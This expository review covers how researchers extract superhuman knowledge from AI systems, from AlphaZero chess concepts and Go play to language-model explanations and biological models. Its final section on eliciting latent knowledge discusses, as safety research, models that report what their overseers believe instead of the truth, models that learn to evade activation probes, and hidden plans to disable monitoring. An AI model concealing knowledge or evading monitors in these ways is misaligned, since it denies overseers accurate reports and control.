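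The first explanation is harder to separate from computing power. In one puzzle AlphaZero moves its queen into the corner with 31.Qa1 and lets Black start a kingside attack. The grandmaster would have worried about that attack, but AlphaZero had found a tactical answer involving a knight sacrifice on e6. The preprint attributes the difference to calculation. Calculation may also explain the pawn advance to b4, since players who can't calculate what happens without pawns in front of their king have good reason to keep them there. AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions a second, so it may not need such a rule of thumb.

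AlphaZero values a rook relative to a knight as people do, judging by the piece values that McGrath and colleagues inferred from its network. It could still give material as a whole less weight than people do when the alternative is space or activity, but a few sacrifices aren't enough to establish that.

The puzzles also exaggerate the contrast between AlphaZero and human players, because the novelty filter favoured concepts more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. In most positions, AlphaZero and a grandmaster may well play the same move for the same reason. Measuring how differently they play overall would require comparing their moves in a random sample of positions.

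## Getting superhuman knowledge out of other systems

Schut and colleagues suggest that their methods could form a framework for finding concepts in other AI systems, but they tried the methods only on AlphaZero. Chess made several steps much easier than they would be in other domains. Other researchers have looked for machine knowledge in Go programs, language models and models of DNA, mostly with different methods.

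### What chess provided

Schut and colleagues took better and worse lines of play from AlphaZero's search tree. They used saved checkpoints of AlphaZero both to choose positions and to serve as students. They had good reason to trust AlphaZero's preferences because the rules of chess decide who has won. They could also compare its games with grandmasters' games, and the grandmasters were already used to learning from positions and moves.

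Language models and models of biological data have only some of these advantages.

| Used in chess | Language models | Models of biological data |
|---|---|---|
| Search tree with better and worse plans | Usually none, but a model can write several answers for ranking | None, since the output is a prediction rather than a plan |
| Saved checkpoints | Available, though often only to the developer | Available, though often only to the developer |
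| Reliable judge | Proof checkers and software tests, but nothing similar for most advice | Experiments and patient data, which are slow and expensive |
| Record of human play | Huge, but also the training data | Scientific literature, which the model cannot take as input |
| Experts who learn from examples | Yes, for text | Hardly, for raw sequences |

Ranked answers from a language model can partly replace the search tree. If the model answers the same question several times, its best and worst answers form a pair much like a chosen and a subpar rollout. But the answers have to be ranked, and if people or another model rank them, a concept found by comparing the answers may describe only what the judge rates highly.

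It is also harder to show that a concept is new to humans. AlphaZero never saw a human game, whereas a language model learns from human writing, so most of its concepts probably come from people. Researchers could compare its activations on its own text with those on human text, but many of the differences would be in style. A biological model learns from nature and might well contain something nobody knows. However, researchers have to check the literature to find out, because human knowledge of a disease isn't a set of DNA sequences they could run through the same network.

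Prototypes would be of little use in biology either. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* points out that nobody can tell what a DNA sequence means by glancing at it. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, which McGrath joined after the AlphaZero work.

### Learning from a machine's moves

Go players have learned from AlphaGo and its successors without anyone reading the programs' activations. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues quote David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned only by playing itself. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered human joseki, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study and use. According to Silver, players now also consider the idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 reasonable.

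In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how the quality of professional Go play changed from 1950 to 2021. They analysed 5.8 million moves, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move, and a move scored higher the closer the two estimates were. The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

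This measure is fairer than the one in the grandmaster experiment, because a player loses almost nothing for choosing a move almost as good as the program's. It still counts a program's judgement as correct, so players who train with similar programs may gain a little just by sharing those programs' preferences.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games. After 2016, players left known sequences sooner than the earlier trend would predict. Before the superhuman programs, these novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

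There is good evidence that players adapted what they had learned from the programs to new positions, rather than just memorising moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. We can't tell from these results what the players had learned, or whether it was a set of general ideas or many small corrections.

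Other changes after 2016 could have contributed to the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI's effect on elite chess players, summarises a natural experiment in Go that makes this less likely. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison is imperfect because the soldiers may also have had less time to train, but the grandmaster experiment had no comparison group.

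The same paper cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play in Go stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol almost a year before the program's release. The delay suggests that players learned less from a few famous games than from a program they could query at home. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly concludes that people's decisions seem to improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning.

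Even so, the programs remain far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and says no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it. Much of this gap may come from computation that nobody can teach, and some may come from knowledge that players can't work out from the programs' moves.

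Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated the introduction of AlphaZero in chess as a natural experiment. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they call the result the first causal evidence that unsupervised AI affects how people produce ideas. However, open-source programs modelled on AlphaZero soon followed, so it may be hard to separate the influence of AlphaZero's own games from that of the new engines.

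### A controlled test of learning by watching

The best-controlled evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues had 1,155 people collect points by making ten moves through a network of nodes. Each link gave between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400, but people tend to avoid losses.

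The participants belonged to 30 populations, each with five generations. In half the populations, everyone was human. In the other half, the first generation consisted of five people and three programs that had learned the best strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Members of each later generation saw the average scores of some players from the previous generation and chose one player to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, copied the moves and then solved the same networks themselves. Finally, they solved new networks for the next generation to watch.

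| | Human-only populations | Populations that began with programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy appeared among the human players | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Humans used it in the last generation | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Later players who described accepting losses | Almost none, except in one population | About 30–50% |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, in the second-to-last generation, and four others learned it from that person. The populations that began with programs still scored higher in the last generation, even though no one in that generation had watched a program directly. Because every network was different, players had to learn a general strategy rather than a sequence of moves.

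This is a much stronger test than the grandmaster experiment because members of the human-only populations also practised and watched other players, so neither activity can explain the difference. But the strategy can be stated in one short sentence, "accept losses early". The concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 has no such summary, and four examples may not be enough to teach a concept like that.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy must be hard for people to discover, easy for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do if it is to last among them. In their experiment, 87% of learners chose the demonstrator with the highest score. A chess player would find the advantage of a quiet move whose benefit appears eight moves later harder to see than a score.

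They give AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a case where people have so far failed to learn from a system that outperforms them. Its predictions have not led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. Biologists can use the predictions anyway, so they have less reason to learn the underlying knowledge than a chess player, who has to find moves without help during a game.

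The Go and chess players in these studies learned without concept vectors. The vectors are worth using for teaching only if puzzles selected with them teach players more than the same number of hours with an ordinary engine. Nobody has yet made that comparison.

### Explanations in words

A player who sees only moves has to work out the reasons for them. A written explanation could give the reasons, but it has to be correct and simple enough to use.

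The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a strict standard for machine explanations in 1988. Under what he called ultra-strong machine learning, a system must teach people something that improves their own performance. Researchers now test for this by comparing two groups:

E = τₑₓ − τₕ

Here τₑₓ is the average score on new problems after studying the machine's explanations, and τₕ is the average after studying examples alone. The system meets the standard if E is reliably above zero. Earlier systems met this standard with explanation templates that experts wrote by hand. One taught people to win a small game, and another helped them rediscover merge sort, a method for sorting lists.

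In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the templates with language models. They wanted to teach people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. If there are eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, the maximum. A test that separates one location from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average.

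A learning program found this strategy and wrote it as logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into English and summarised them, and other language models scored the resulting explanations. The researchers checked the highest-scoring ones for errors before using them.

The researchers divided 144 people into three groups. Forty learned from examples and feedback, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests in new circuits and in two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups' scores did not differ significantly in any task (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

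The language models that acted as judges had predicted a quite different result, rating the pipeline's explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had helped people learn. The judges gave higher scores for depth and context, and the resulting explanations were long. Shymanski and colleagues also found that poor explanations can still satisfy users. Neither human satisfaction nor a model's rating is a good substitute for testing what people can do after reading an explanation.

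The experts' short explanations did help one subgroup in the circuit task, the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. This result is less reliable because the researchers looked at several subgroups after finding no overall effect. It is consistent with earlier work in which explanations did harm when they were harder to understand than the problem was to solve.

The study tested one set of explanations, written with models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show that language models can't teach. Ai and colleagues say in their title only that such explanations "do not yet suffice". Experts could check the explanations because people already knew the strategy, but nobody could check an explanation of a concept in M−H in the same way.

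More recent chess models can give reasons for good moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model with four billion parameters that receives the internal representations of a separate chess network, which plays well but can't explain its moves. The researchers first trained QUEEN to answer questions about chess concepts using these representations. They then had it analyse the positions after its best candidate moves and combine the results into an explanation of the current position, and trained it on these explanations. After seven rounds of this process, QUEEN's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, the level of a typical grandmaster.

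QUEEN's method connects explanations to play more closely than asking a language model to comment on an engine's move. Each explanation draws on the positions that follow, so better analysis should improve both the explanations and the moves. But QUEEN's playing rating doesn't measure how much its readers learn, and its explanation of a good move may not give the real reason for it. To test QUEEN as a teacher, researchers could give some players its explanations and others only its moves, then compare their results on new positions.

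QUEEN is also weaker than AlphaZero and explains its moves in ordinary English. If AlphaZero uses a concept that has no name, QUEEN would have to describe it with existing words and might replace it with the nearest familiar concept.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed using new words to solve this problem. Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a language model's vocabulary and give it an arbitrary embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They then train only those numbers, so that prompts containing the word lead to one kind of answer rather than another.

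In one experiment, researchers tried to capture what Gemma, a small Google language model, rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the training pairs, much as AlphaZero's search supplied better and worse lines. When prompts asked for answers that were extremely "good" in the sense learned from these pairs, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite.

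The new word clearly has some effect, but the comparison is between two extremes. Finding out whether the model's idea of a good answer differs from ours would also require comparing the new word with the ordinary word "good". Even then, people could use the new word in prompts but wouldn't know what it meant.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, asks the model to define the word. The researchers trained Gemma on words for seven familiar concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then asked Gemma to describe each word in English and tested the description by putting it into prompts in place of the word. An accurate description should change the answers in the same way as the word does.

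They measured how far each version moved Gemma's answers from its usual ones toward the training examples. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, long descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. Results varied by concept; the new word that made Gemma use "like" more often worked almost perfectly, but its description closed only 32% of the gap.

A description can pass this test because it influences models, even if it tells human readers very little. For example, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers, though few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

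Most of these concepts were human ones, chosen because the researchers could check the results. One that came closer to M−H was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned higher probability, a quality that people would struggle to define. The method learned this word together with words for shorter answers and answers with more numbers, and could then combine the three in prompts.

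A similar test for AlphaZero would require a chess network that understands language, such as QUEEN. A researcher could give QUEEN a description of a concept and see whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in prototypes it had not seen. This would at least separate useful descriptions from vague ones such as "improve your pieces", though human players would still have to test whether they could use the descriptions.

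*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes a hypothetical chess tutor that uses new words in conversation. The tutor would work out what a player already understands, introduce a concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", and design puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters couldn't do with their puzzles. The paper reports no experiments, and it notes that such a tutor would be hard to evaluate because every conversation would be different.

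### Findings from biological models

Goodfire has tried to extract scientific knowledge by reading models' activations, which is closer to what Schut and colleagues did. Its work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, shows how much a network can learn about biology without labels. Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, and knowing which species the sequence comes from should help it do so.

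Goodfire averaged Evo 2's activations over random stretches of DNA from each of more than 2,400 bacterial species. It then looked for a small set of directions in which distances between species matched their distances on the known evolutionary tree. With ten directions, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.98 on the species used for fitting and about 0.9 on held-out branches of the tree.

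This resembles the earlier search for human concepts in AlphaZero, since biologists already knew the tree and supplied its distances. It isn't clear that Evo 2 represents ancestry itself. Goodfire could predict the same ten dimensions, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often combinations of up to four DNA letters occur in each genome. Related species tend to have similar frequencies, so a network that had learned only these frequencies would also appear to represent the tree.

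The study also found that the species lie along a curved surface in the full activation space, and that distances along this surface match the tree. Goodfire argues that sparse autoencoders don't capture such shapes well. A method that assumes concepts are linear and looks for one direction per concept, as Schut and colleagues' does, could miss them too.

A second project led to a new hypothesis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model of the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades and had trained a classifier on its activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

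Goodfire decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, rather than to fragment length.

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that did not need Pleiades. Goodfire started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 possible features, and kept 11. It then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. The results are AUROC values, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance.

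| Features used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap a great deal. The result for fragment length is probably better than chance, but the test can't show that it is better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal might come from how the samples were collected rather than from the disease. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* nevertheless describes the work as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). That is a strong claim for a test this small. Studies with more patients are under way.

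The finding is also closer to what people already knew than AlphaZero's concepts are supposed to be. Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. Goodfire presents the method, fairly, as a way to decide which of many possible hypotheses to test first.

In one respect, though, this transfers knowledge better than the chess puzzles do. Any laboratory can understand "look at the length of the fragments" and test it on new patients without access to the model, and the results can show whether it is wrong. There is no comparable statement of AlphaZero's concepts, so testing them depends on AlphaZero's own evaluations and on what individual players manage to learn.

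### Eliciting latent knowledge

Searching a network for concepts without using human labels could also help with AI safety. Developers often train and check AI systems by judging their answers, which works less well when a system has information that its judges can't verify.

In a standard example, an AI system guards a diamond. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The system's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. But if its training rewarded answers that people judged correct, it may still answer that the diamond is safe, because anyone watching the camera would agree. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a system to report the information it holds.

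A probe trained on human labels doesn't solve this problem, because if people mistakenly label the scene with the photograph "safe", the probe may learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true. An unsupervised method needs no labels, so mistaken labels can't distort what it learns.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) developed such a method for language models. They write each statement in two versions, one saying that it is true and the other that it is false. They then look for a direction in the activations that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with

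p⁺ + p⁻ ≈ 1

and neither close to ½. Truth satisfies these conditions, since exactly one version can be correct. Schut and colleagues also use contrasting pairs, but theirs consist of lines that AlphaZero prefers and lines it rejects.

Burns has argued that methods of this type should still work on systems that know more than people do. The AlphaZero study provides some support for this. AlphaZero is far stronger at chess than any human, and researchers found directions in its activations without specifying in advance what to look for. They then used these directions to select examples that improved another network's play. This suggests that at least some superhuman knowledge is stored in a form that simple methods can read.

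But the chess study solved an easier problem, because Schut and colleagues were looking for any useful concept, whereas an overseer needs the answer to a particular question. Finding a direction that separates good lines from bad ones doesn't show which concept it represents, and neither does finding one that satisfies Burns's conditions. "What a typical person would believe" can satisfy those conditions as well as "what is true" can, because a typical person also accepts one version of a statement and rejects the other. In the diamond example, the two directions give opposite answers.

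In chess, the researchers could check their results against a strong program or the outcome of a game. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge matters most when no such check exists. Researchers can test a method on questions with known answers, but it may still fail on the questions that people can't answer.

The method also isn't guaranteed to find every concept. Schut and colleagues searched two layers for sparse, linear concepts, and only in positions where a late checkpoint and the final network disagreed. They acknowledge that they found only a subset of the possible concepts. This hardly matters to a chess coach, who benefits from each useful idea, but it matters to someone checking whether a system is dangerous, because even if every concept found is harmless, one that was missed could be a plan to disable the system's monitoring.

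The paper's filters for teachability and novelty could make this worse. A safety researcher couldn't discard a concept just because it was hard to teach. Requiring novelty wouldn't make sense either, because the researcher may need to find a familiar concept such as deception.

AlphaZero's training also gave it no incentive to mislead people, because nothing in that training depended on what people concluded from its activations. Schut and colleagues used the same search statistics that determine AlphaZero's moves, so those statistics directly record its preferences. By contrast, a language model's ranking of its own answers is just another output, which training may have shaped to please readers.

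Reading activations is still safer than relying on what a model says about itself, but it can have the same problem. If developers trained a model to avoid triggering a probe, the model might learn to represent the same information in a form the probe can't detect.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* accepts that conversation is a poor tool for studying a model that deceives successfully, and recommends more complete analysis of the model's internals when the stakes are high. It also suggests combining the two methods by questioning a model while changing its activations, then checking whether its explanations match the changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it did not control. AlphaZero would be a poor test case because it can't talk and has no reason to deceive.
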